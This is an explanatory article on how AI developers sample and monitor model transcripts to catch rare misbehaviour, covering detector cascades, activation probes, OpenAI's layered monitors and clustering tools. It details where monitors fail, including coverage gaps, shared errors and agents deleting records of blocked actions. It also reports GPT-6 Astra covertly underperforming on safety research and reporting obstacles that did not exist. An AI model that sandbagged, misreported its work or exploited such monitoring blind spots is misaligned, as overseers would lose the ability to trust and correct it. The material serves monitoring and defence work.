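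In simulated audits with 1,000 to 8,000 human labels, Threadsafe's confidence intervals were about three-quarters as wide as those of a method that used the same predictions but sampled uniformly. But people had rated 7.6% of the main set of comments as toxic, so even a uniform sample of 1,000 would contain dozens of toxic comments, whereas an adaptive search for one-in-a-million failures may begin with no examples.

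Developers usually start with known cases. When a type of attack was too rare to find at random, *Gandalf the Red* sometimes searched for prompts whose embeddings resembled a chosen text. The classifier then learns from examples similar to the known one. Each round would probably make the score better at finding similar cases, but transcripts with other kinds of failure could keep scoring low. Reserving part of every round for uniform sampling gives those transcripts a reasonable chance of selection, though if such failures occur in one transcript in a million, the developer may wait a long time for the first one.

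The developer must also set each round's selection chances before it draws that round's sample, and decide in advance when to stop sampling. If it stops as soon as it finds a severe case, the estimate will tend to be too high.

### What should define the strata?

A developer can also form strata from facts about a transcript, without training a model to score it. A poor choice of strata makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided that every transcript belongs to exactly one stratum and the developer samples from every stratum.

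Access to tools is an obvious way to group transcripts for sampling, since a model that can run commands can do more damage than one that can only write. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools. In the running example, agent runs make up 1% of transcripts and contain half of the severe cases. The other 50 cases are scattered among 99 million ordinary conversations, where a model can still deceive a user, for example, without any tools. These scattered cases cause most of the uncertainty, so Neyman allocation assigns only about 9% of the reading to agent runs.

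Long runs give an agent more opportunities to misbehave, but they also take longer to read. When reading times differ, the best allocation divides each stratum's share of the sample by the square root of the reading time per transcript. If two strata have the same incidence and transcripts in one take four times as long to read, the developer should read that stratum at half the rate. Length can be a misleading guide to risk because it depends largely on the task. A single command can delete a database, and agents that divide a plan among themselves may each leave only a short record.

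Blocked actions show that an agent tried something it was not allowed to do, as in the Medicare case, but they show only what the existing controls stopped. An agent with excessive permissions can do serious harm without being blocked, so its run would fall into the stratum that looks safest. The number of blocked actions also rises when a developer tightens its controls, even if the agents behave as before. An agent that deletes the record of a blocked action moves its own run into a stratum that people rarely read.

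Transcripts from new models and newly added tools should be sampled more heavily, because a score trained on older traffic may miss the new failures they introduce. If a new model is on limited release, a monitor may be able to read every transcript it produces, so that each severe case counts exactly once in the estimate. A developer that samples a new model's transcripts at ten times the rate of an older model's will find about ten times as many cases even if the two are equally safe, so it should compare the weighted estimates rather than the raw counts.

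### Correcting a classifier's count

A developer could skip most of the reading and let a classifier label all the traffic. The share of transcripts that the classifier flags would be wrong, but the developer could try to correct it with the classifier's known error rates. If θ is the true incidence, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of transcripts flagged is

m = rθ + f(1 − θ).

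Solving for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

θ = (m − f) / (r − f).

The developer estimates r and f by having people check a random subsample of the classifier's decisions. The correction works well when the condition is common. If a classifier with 90% recall (r) and a 5% false-positive rate (f) flags 22% of transcripts, the corrected incidence is (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 20%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in f would hardly change this estimate.

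When cases are rare, the same small error makes the corrected count useless. In the running example, the detector with a 1% false-positive rate flagged 99 severe cases along with about a million false alarms. The correction subtracts the expected false alarms from the total, which should leave the 99 real cases. But if the true false-positive rate is 1% and the developer believes it is 1.01%, the corrected count is about −10,000 severe cases, while a belief of 0.99% gives about +10,000.

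No realistic audit can measure the false-positive rate, f, precisely enough. Checking 100,000 harmless transcripts would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points, equivalent to about 63,000 cases. To reduce the margin to 100 cases, people would have to check about 40 billion harmless transcripts, more than the service produces in a year. The false-positive rate would also have to stay constant throughout.

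Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The correction can't help here, where false alarms outnumber real cases ten thousand to one.

The formula also assumes that the classifier makes errors equally often in every kind of transcript. Yue and Vance show that uneven errors can reverse a trend. They had Claude Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, label 1.25 million news comments that people had already rated. Among comments that people considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it at least four times. Replies deep in a discussion address other people more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the human ratings showed a slight fall.

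Correcting for Haiku's overall error rates steepened the false trend to 2.02 points per level. The correction subtracts the same false-alarm rate f at every level, which leaves the slope unchanged, and then divides by r − f, which is less than one and so makes the slope steeper. A developer comparing agent runs with ordinary chats could make the same mistake if its classifier produced more false alarms on one than on the other.

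Stratified sampling avoids the subtraction. The developer uses the classifier's flags only to form strata, and people read random samples of both flagged and unflagged transcripts. A false alarm counts as zero once someone has read it, so the developer doesn't need to know f.

The weights magnify readers' mistakes. With the 90,000/10,000 split, each harmless unmarked transcript that a reader reports as severe adds 9,900 cases to the estimated total. When Pinterest's estimates change unexpectedly, experts check the items that affect the result most before the company accepts the change as real.

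## How do chains of detectors narrow the traffic?

Sampling can estimate how often severe cases occur, but it leaves most of the traffic unread. To catch cases in time to act, a developer has to run a detector on everything, and a single detector with a 1% false-positive rate would send reviewers a million false alarms a day. Developers therefore build cascades, which are chains of detectors where each stage uses more compute than the one before it and examines only what that one passed on.

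Suppose the developer in the running example uses three stages. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text, examines all 100 million transcripts. A small language model examines what the probe passes on, and a large language model examines what the small one passes on. The probe has 95% recall, and each language model has 90%. Each stage passes on 1% of the harmless transcripts it receives.

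Recall multiplies across the stages, so the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 77%, of the severe cases. The false-positive rates also multiply, to 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. People therefore receive about 77 severe cases and 100 false alarms a day, which two people could read in full. Precision is 43%, compared with 0.01% for the single detector, but recall is lower, since the single detector caught 99 of the 100 cases.

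### Shared errors

These multiplications are correct only if each stage's rate describes the transcripts that stage receives. Developers often test each detector separately on ordinary traffic, and multiplying those rates assumes that the stages make independent errors. But the same harmless transcript can trigger several detectors. If a user asks an agent to delete a folder of old backups, a probe may flag the deletion, and a language model may flag it for the same reason. A model that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary transcripts could wrongly flag 10% of those a probe has already flagged.

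| Point in the cascade | Severe cases left | Harmless transcripts left, independent errors | Harmless transcripts left, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 99,999,900 | 99,999,900 |
| After the probe | 95 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| After the small model | 86 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| After the large model | 77 | 100 | 10,000 |

In the last column, both language models pass on 10% of the harmless transcripts they receive. About 10,000 false alarms remain, precision falls below 1%, and the developer needs about 105 full-time readers instead of two.

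Shared errors do improve recall, because the cascade loses fewer severe cases in total when its stages miss mostly the same ones. If the misses overlapped completely, three detectors with standalone recalls of 95%, 90% and 90% would together catch 90 cases instead of 77. But the 13 extra cases would come with thousands of extra false alarms.

A developer can make the stages' errors more independent by giving each stage different evidence. Two language models that read the same transcript are likely to misread it in similar ways, but a record of network connections can show whether an agent reached an outside server, regardless of what the transcript contains.

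### What a cascade costs

Let c₀, c₁ and c₂ be the cost of running the probe, the small model and the large model on one transcript. Let f₀ and f₁ be the shares of transcripts that the probe and the small model pass on. These are almost the same as their false-positive rates, because nearly everything they receive is harmless. The average cost per transcript is

c₀ + f₀·c₁ + f₀·f₁·c₂.

Suppose the probe costs a thousandth of a cent per transcript, the small model a tenth of a cent, and the large model ten cents. If the probe and the small model each pass on 1% of their input, each of the three stages averages a thousandth of a cent per transcript monitored, so monitoring 100 million transcripts a day costs $3,000. Running the large model on all of them would cost $10 million. If shared errors make the small model pass on 10%, the cost rises to $12,000, still far less than the extra readers'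 wages.

The probe's pass rate, f₀, appears in both later terms, so if the probe passes on 10% of the traffic instead of 1%, every later cost rises tenfold and the daily bill comes to $21,000. This gives developers a reason to make the probe strict, but a stricter probe discards more of the severe cases.

### Why the first stage sets the ceiling

If the probe discards a severe case, no later stage receives it. With a probe that has 95% recall, the cascade can catch at most 95 of the 100 cases, even if both language models are perfect. A miss by the large model lowers recall by the same amount, but the developer can store the 10,000 or so transcripts that reach the large model each day and re-examine them with a better model later. Re-examining the 99 million that the probe discarded would require the expensive search that the cascade was built to avoid.

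At the first stage, false alarms are much less serious than missed cases, because later stages can remove false alarms. Developers therefore tune the first stage for high recall. A probe scores each transcript, and the developer flags those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the severe cases but also flags more harmless transcripts.

Suppose a lower threshold raises the probe's recall from 95% to 99% but makes it pass on 5% of harmless transcripts instead of 1%. The cascade then catches about 80 severe cases a day instead of 77. If the later stages still pass on 1% each, false alarms rise from 100 to 500 a day, which adds about 33 hours of reading. Whether three more cases are worth four more readers depends on how much damage each case does. The extra reading would probably take less time than this, because the newly flagged transcripts have the lowest probe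 scores of those passed on and should be easier for the language models to reject.

### How activation probes work

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, that it uses to predict what comes next. A linear probe is a logistic classifier that works on these activations instead of on embeddings. If x is the list of activations, w the list of learned weights and b a constant, the probability that the text is harmful is

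p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The number z inside the function is called a logit. A logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 50%, and higher logits mean higher probabilities.

Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations while writing its answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, so a developer has to train a new one for each model.

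Training is harder than it looks from the formula, because people or other models label whole conversations as harmful or harmless, but a probe that runs while a model is writing must score every token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless question and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that question.

Cunningham and colleagues make two changes to avoid this. They average the logits over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. They also weight each position's contribution to the training error by

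exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged logit at position t and the sum runs over all positions. Positions with low scores then count for very little, so the training barely penalises the probe for treating the opening as harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, which is appropriate because a single flag is enough to stop an answer.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about weapons. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, the public collection of chats. About 1.4% of the attempts still succeeded. The probe did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one about three times that size, which the researchers had trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

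### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping users make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It trains them on examples generated from a constitution, a set of written rules about what is allowed. The first version examined prompts and answers separately. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

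In the newer system, a probe scores every exchange as Claude writes. When the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, including the user's prompt. The system then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

Here, the probe's evidence still counts after the classifier has examined the exchange, so only a clearly negative classifier score can overturn a strongly positive probe score. In the three-stage example, a later stage simply overruled an earlier one.

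Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare the system with three other designs.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
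|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The compute formula reproduces the largest reported saving. In the cascade of two classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for 77% of this, which matches the share the researchers report. Replacing it with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, reduces the average to 0.055 units. This is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the published figures.

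The headline comparison of 0.38% with 0.05% overstates the reduction in refusals. Anthropic's own implementation of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries, so the new system cut refusals by about a third. The original 0.38% also came from only 5,000 conversations, or about 19 additional refusals, and it counted conversations instead of queries.

The table also suggests that the stages share most of their errors. A single classifier refused 0.038% of queries. Putting a first stage that passes on 10% of traffic in front of a similar classifier would cut that rate to about 0.004% if their errors were independent, but the cascade of two classifiers refused 0.036%. This comparison is rough, because the cascade used a newer classifier and some refusals were presumably correct. Still, the first stage seems to have saved a lot of computing power and removed very few false alarms.

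A probe and a separate classifier may share fewer errors than two separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a classifier were less closely correlated than those of two classifiers, and that combining a probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. They measured this on attempted attacks, so the result may not hold for false alarms on ordinary traffic. They also chose the combination weights on the test data, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be on new data.

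The last column of the table comes from tests in which people tried to defeat each design. The researchers counted a vulnerability as serious when one attack obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found 13 in about 695,000 attempts against the older design and one in about 198,000 against the newest. At the older design's rate, they would expect to find about four in 198,000 attempts, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance, so the result is weak evidence that the new design is harder to defeat. The tests also don't measure the share of harmful requests that each design catches in normal use.

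A refusal rate of 0.05% works well for a system that blocks answers automatically, because it affects only one query in 2,000. In the running example, it would mean 50,000 flags a day. Even if these included all 100 severe cases, precision would be only 0.2%, and reading the flags would take more than 500 people. A developer that wanted people to review the flags would need at least one more stage.

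### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Some cybersecurity requests are among the hardest to classify, because a person defending a network asks many of the same questions as a person attacking one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. Google DeepMind drew on the findings for the probes it now runs on its public Gemini services.

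The cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is at or below the lower threshold, and flags it immediately if the score is at or above the upper one. A language model examines only the prompts in between, where the probe is least certain.

If transcripts that score above the probe's upper threshold are flagged immediately, the language model doesn't have to check obvious attacks, but no later stage can remove the probe's highest-scoring false alarms. If one harmless transcript in 10,000 scored above that threshold, the running example would have 10,000 false alarms a day that the language model never examined. To detect very rare misbehaviour, a developer would have to set the upper threshold extremely high or not use one.

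The researchers chose thresholds that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as ten percentage points of missed attacks. In the running example, one percentage point of false alarms is a million transcripts and ten percentage points of misses is ten severe cases. Under these weights, one missed case would count as much as 100,000 false alarms. That may be reasonable for a system that blocks prompts, but a developer whose staff read every flag might choose different weights.

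The best cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts were equally long, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, according to the cost formula. The larger saving presumably comes from either different thresholds or shorter prompts among those sent to Flash. The confidence intervals are wide and many overlap, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain.

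Neither the probe nor Flash would come close to the precision people need on its own. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and Flash wrongly flagged 0.3%, which would produce 700,000 and 300,000 false alarms a day in the running example. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, and Flash missed 14%. These results come from test prompts and cover only what users wrote, so they don't show how well a similar probe would detect misbehaviour in a model's own actions.

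### Long prompts and long runs

Long transcripts give a detector more chances to be wrong. If a monitor checks an agent after every action and wrongly flags one harmless check in 10,000, the chance of at least one false flag in a run of 1,000 checks is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

If all of the day's one million agent runs were that long, about 95,000 harmless runs would be flagged. To reduce the per-run false-positive rate to 1%, the monitor would have to raise a false flag in only about one of every 100,000 checks. Both figures assume that errors are independent. In practice, an unusual but harmless task may trigger the same false flag repeatedly within one run, so fewer runs would be flagged.

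A developer could require two flags before escalating a run. If errors are independent, this would cut the false-positive rate per run from 9.5% to about 0.5%. But an agent may need only one action to delete a database, and this rule would miss the run if only that action were flagged.

Kramár and colleagues ran into the same problem with long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens in their tests. A probe produces a value for each token, and the researchers compared ways of combining these values into one score.

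| Detector | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the whole prompt | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

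Averaging scores over the whole prompt missed nearly every attack in long prompts, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outweighed the few harmful ones. Taking the highest moving average found the attacks but raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to almost 14%, since a longer prompt has more places where the score can rise by chance. The selected probe divides the prompt into overlapping windows of ten tokens, gives more weight to the tokens it has learned are informative within each window, and takes the highest result. On long prompts, it missed far fewer attacks than the whole-prompt average and raised far fewer false alarms than the highest moving average.

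The selected probe was trained only on short prompts. Training a different probe on long prompts gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations were too large to keep in the processors' memory. Developers who monitor agents will probably face the same choice, since long runs also produce very many activations.

### OpenAI's four layers

Both cascades focus on misuse rather than misalignment, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a cascade for detecting misbehaviour by the company's own models.

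Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI has tuned to catch as many cases as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. Layer 1 is a language model that reviews an agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reviewer has the same context the agent had when it acted, which should help it distinguish an agent that broke a rule from one that was never told about the rule.

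Layer 2 is an investigative agent that examines what the reviewer flags. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, including earlier work that the agent had to summarise during a long run to make room in its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. The investigator can also check what an evaluation was meant to test and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses one investigator for security incidents that may need intervention, such as an agent escaping its sandbox, and another for behaviour worth studying.

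Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that, for sensitive workloads, Layer 3 compares the transcript with network records and other data before deciding whether to alert a person. This layer probably reduces shared errors the most, because it uses evidence from outside the transcript. That evidence could also reveal actions an agent had removed from its logs.

#### The random 5%

OpenAI also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. A random sample like this lets a developer estimate how much its first stage misses. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment.

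Sending a random 5% of the unflagged traffic to the language models hardly raises the ceiling on recall, but it allows an estimate of how many severe cases the probe misses. In the running example, the probe misses five a day, so the sample contains one of them every four days on average. After 100 days, about 25 would have reached the small language model, and the two language models would have caught about 20. Each of these counts as 20 missed cases, because the sample is one-twentieth of the unflagged traffic, which gives a total of about 400. Dividing by the language models' combined recall of 81% raises the estimate to about 500, or five a day. The estimate still leaves out any kind of misbehaviour that both language models also overlook.

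Gathering this information takes a lot of computation and human review. A random 5% of the unflagged traffic is about five million transcripts a day, five times as many as the probe flagged. If each language model passed on 1% of the transcripts it received, people would get about 500 false alarms a day in addition to the original 100. The number would be lower if the stages tended to make the same errors, because the language models would then usually clear transcripts that the probe had cleared. OpenAI's internal traffic may be much smaller than the traffic in this example, which would make it easier to check the same percentage.

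#### Workloads that skip the probes

Two kinds of activity skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1. One is frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its most capable models by rewarding successful behaviour. The other is internal use of Codex. NDTV Profit attributes this exemption to the sensitivity of the probes but does not explain what that means. It may mean the probes would flag a large share of this activity, in which case they would save little money because the reviewer would still have to examine most of it.

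Skipping the probes lets later stages catch misbehaviour that the probes would have missed. In the running example, sending everything straight to the small language model would raise the cascade's recall from 77% to 81%. It would also raise the cost of the small model from $1,000 to $100,000 a day and send the large model 100 times as many transcripts. This is easier to justify for training runs and internal agents, which may have access to the developer's own systems, than for all public traffic.

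OpenAI reviews these workloads whenever the agent finishes responding to an instruction (the end of a turn) or summarises its earlier work. A single turn can last for hours, so the company is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart, or at least 48 in a 24-hour run. At one false flag per 10,000 checks, a run with 48 checks would have about a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, compared with 9.5% for 1,000 checks. However, an agent could act for up to half an hour before the reviewer examined its actions.

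#### Coverage and missing rates

A cascade can only catch misbehaviour in the traffic it receives. Diario TI reports that the Hugging Face incident began during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. For less capable models above a certain capability level, it monitors most workloads.

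Coverage multiplies the cascade's recall as another stage would. If detectors examined traffic containing only 80% of the severe cases, the three-stage cascade would catch about 62 cases a day instead of 77. Extending the monitors to the remaining traffic would then add more cases than making the large language model perfect.

The accounts in NDTV Profit and Diario TI don't give the recall, false-positive rate or pass rate of any of OpenAI's layers, so outsiders can't use the formulas above to estimate how many cases the system loses or what it costs. The company's successful replay of the Hugging Face incident shows that its monitors can detect one known case, but measuring recall requires many cases, including some that the monitors miss.

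A later finding suggests that cascades can miss a substantial share of subtle misbehaviour. OpenAI researchers noticed that, when working on safety research, GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. The company's misalignment monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment in most of these sessions, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Astra's written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do poor work, so a reviewer looking there for signs of deception had little to find. An investigative agent might have recognised the pattern by comparing sessions, but a cascade starts such an investigation only after an earlier layer raises a flag.

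## How can misbehaviour of an unknown kind be found?

A developer can search for failures that existing detectors miss, such as Astra's poor work on safety research, by looking for transcripts that differ from the rest, grouping similar transcripts and summarising each group, or following up conversations that left a user unhappy. These methods don't need a description of the failure in advance, but they work much better for common failures than for rare ones.

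### Scoring how unusual a transcript is

Anomaly detection starts with transcripts that the developer has reason to consider normal. A program represents each one as a list of numbers, using either an embedding of its text or the activations the model computed while writing it. The program then calculates what is typical of these lists and scores each new transcript by how far its list departs from that. People or a monitor read the highest-scoring transcripts.

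A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis proposed in 1936:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here, x is the new transcript's list of numbers, μ is the average list in the normal collection, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.

Suppose each list contained only the number of tool calls, with a standard deviation of 10, and the number of blocked actions, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two varied independently. A transcript with 20 more tool calls and 5 more blocked actions than average would have a distance of √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4. The blocked actions contribute more because they are five standard deviations above average, while the tool calls are only two. If the two numbers normally rose together, a transcript with many blocked actions and few tool calls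 would have a larger distance than if they varied independently.

Real lists are much longer. A layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, produces 4,096 numbers for each token, so Σ has more than eight million distinct entries to estimate. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler version that ignores correlations. It takes the change in activations from one layer to the next, subtracts the average change, and divides each number by its standard deviation. A small deviation from the average therefore counts heavily if that number hardly varies in normal use.

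A single average describes traffic poorly when the traffic mixes recipes, legal questions and software. A transcript halfway between two common topics may lie close to the average and still resemble nothing else. Density scores handle such transcripts better. The local outlier factor, for example, compares a transcript's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own.

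Agent runs are harder to represent because averaging the embeddings of all the steps can hide a strange one, just as averaging a probe's scores hid attacks in long prompts. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested standard anomaly detectors on such averages after GPT-5 had inserted one to three invalid steps into otherwise sensible plans. The best detector caught 57% of the altered plans.

Advani then trained a small network that reads the steps in order and checks whether they fit the task and follow a normal sequence. It caught 91% of the altered plans with a precision of 94%, but about half of the test plans were altered. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of valid plans. At that rate, the running example's million agent runs a day would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Its accuracy also fell on plans of more than ten steps, and real agents can take thousands.

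### Do unusual activations reveal misbehaviour?

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations can be used to detect that it is behaving differently from usual. They trained two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They then trained detectors on activations from easy questions with names from the first group, as examples of normal behaviour, and tested whether the detectors could distinguish the two kinds of behaviour on harder questions with new names.

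The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous example a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Detectors that could also learn from unlabelled test examples averaged between 0.78 and 0.94, depending on the method and the model. Detectors trained only on normal examples did somewhat worse, but their task is closer to catching a new failure the first time it occurs.

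Averages hide large differences between tasks. Detection worked well on some arithmetic questions, but for Llama 3.1 8B every average on other subjects was below 0.8, and many were close to guessing. Most tasks were easier in an earlier version with only one normal name and one anomalous name, probably because the detectors were picking up the names. When one detector failed on a task, the others usually did too. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, from the group that did the work, concludes that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that these detectors don't reliably catch.

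Relying on activations may cause some of this weakness. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular cue. Mahalanobis detectors did about as well as chance, while a method that doesn't depend on activation patterns was nearly perfect. The second method also worked on a model trained to make its activations look normal. But researchers had planted these behaviours, and a failure that arises by accident may leave different traces.

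Anomaly scores can also supplement ordinary safety classifiers. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a benchmark that tests classifiers on kinds of failure deliberately left out of their training data. Adding a Mahalanobis detector and a measure of how improbable the text was raised recall on these failures from 39% to 45%.

### The strangest 10,000 transcripts

The most unusual 0.01% of 100 million daily transcripts is 10,000 transcripts, enough to occupy about 105 full-time readers. If severe cases were no more unusual than other transcripts, this group would contain one severe case every 100 days on average.

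A good anomaly score would do better than random reading. Suppose the scores of harmless transcripts and severe cases form two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.94. The 10,000 highest-scoring transcripts would then contain about six of the day's 100 severe cases. This is roughly 600 times as many as random reading would find, but the rest of the 10,000 would be harmless, and readers would miss about 94 severe cases. At an AUROC of 0.78, they would find less than one case every two days.

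Most of the 10,000 would probably be strange for dull reasons, such as a rare language, a corrupted file or a user pasting in random characters. A language model could remove many of these before anyone read them. Checking all 10,000 with the large model from the earlier cascade would cost $1,000 a day, at ten cents each. But that model would need to recognise a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had described to it.

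Severe cases can also look ordinary. The Medicare case, for example, resembles a routine retry. The detector may even treat a failure as normal if it occurs often enough. Calculator hacking was common enough that each example would have many near neighbours, so these examples could have unremarkable density scores.

### Grouping the traffic

A failure that recurs too often for an anomaly detector to flag may still form a recognisable group. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built to find such groups in conversations with Claude. A model first summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the user's request. The system then embeds the summaries and groups them with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the groups settle. A model then names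 each group from a sample of its summaries and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that people can browse.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, 100 million conversations a day would cost about $49,000 daily.

Clio's most useful safety findings were patterns that people would miss by reading one conversation at a time. For example, it found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, staff also used Clio to look for risks they had not anticipated.

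Comparing Clio's groups of conversations with the flags from existing detectors can reveal what those detectors miss. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups with high ratings but few flags. They found that Anthropic's classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material. The same comparison could reveal gaps in a misbehaviour detector, but only if the rating model recognised the misbehaviour.

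Later work has mostly aimed for stronger privacy or larger scale. *Urania* (2025) follows Clio's approach, arranging about 4,000 summaries into about 70 broad groups. It adds differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data hardly changes the probability of any output. A severe case involving only one user therefore can't noticeably change what an analyst sees. *CALLIOPE* (2026) groups conversations without embeddings. In one of its tests, a language model has to pick out a summary inserted from another group. This test rewards coherent groups, whether or not they contain anything rare.

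*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system for agents from the security company Rival. The system groups individual steps instead of whole transcripts, so one strange step doesn't disappear into the average of a long run. In its simplest form, it embeds the steps, groups them with k-means, and uses a language model only to name the groups from small samples, so no language model has to read every step. Engineers can also search the full text directly.

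Once every step belongs to a group, a run becomes a sequence of group labels, and a developer can calculate how often one kind of step follows another. If agents search for passwords after only one in 10,000 denials of access, a run where this happens stands out even though both steps are common on their own. A developer could score a run by adding up −ln(probability) over its transitions. The transition from a denial to a password search would add about 9.2.

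Taxi's simplest method assigns each new step to the nearest existing group, so a new kind of failure could go unnoticed in an old group until someone rebuilt the groups. Recording how far each step lies from its group's centre would reduce this risk. Dar notes that Taxi needs further work to support multi-agent systems.

### Why one case does not make a group

Suppose a developer sorts the day's 100 million transcripts into 10,000 groups of equal size. Even if all 100 severe cases are of the same kind and land in one group, they make up only 1% of that group. If a model names the group from a random sample of 50 summaries, there is a 61% chance that the sample contains no severe cases. If one does appear, the model will probably leave it out of the name. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how such systems can leak private information, prints a naming prompt that tells the model to choose a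 name that reflects most of the items rather than one or two.

If the developer made the groups as small as 100 transcripts, there would be a million group names to read every day. Sampling less of the traffic wouldn't help either, because a random million transcripts contains one severe case on average, and one case can't form a group. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. To protect privacy, Clio's ordinary reports also discard groups with too few accounts or conversations, although its safety investigations don't apply this rule.

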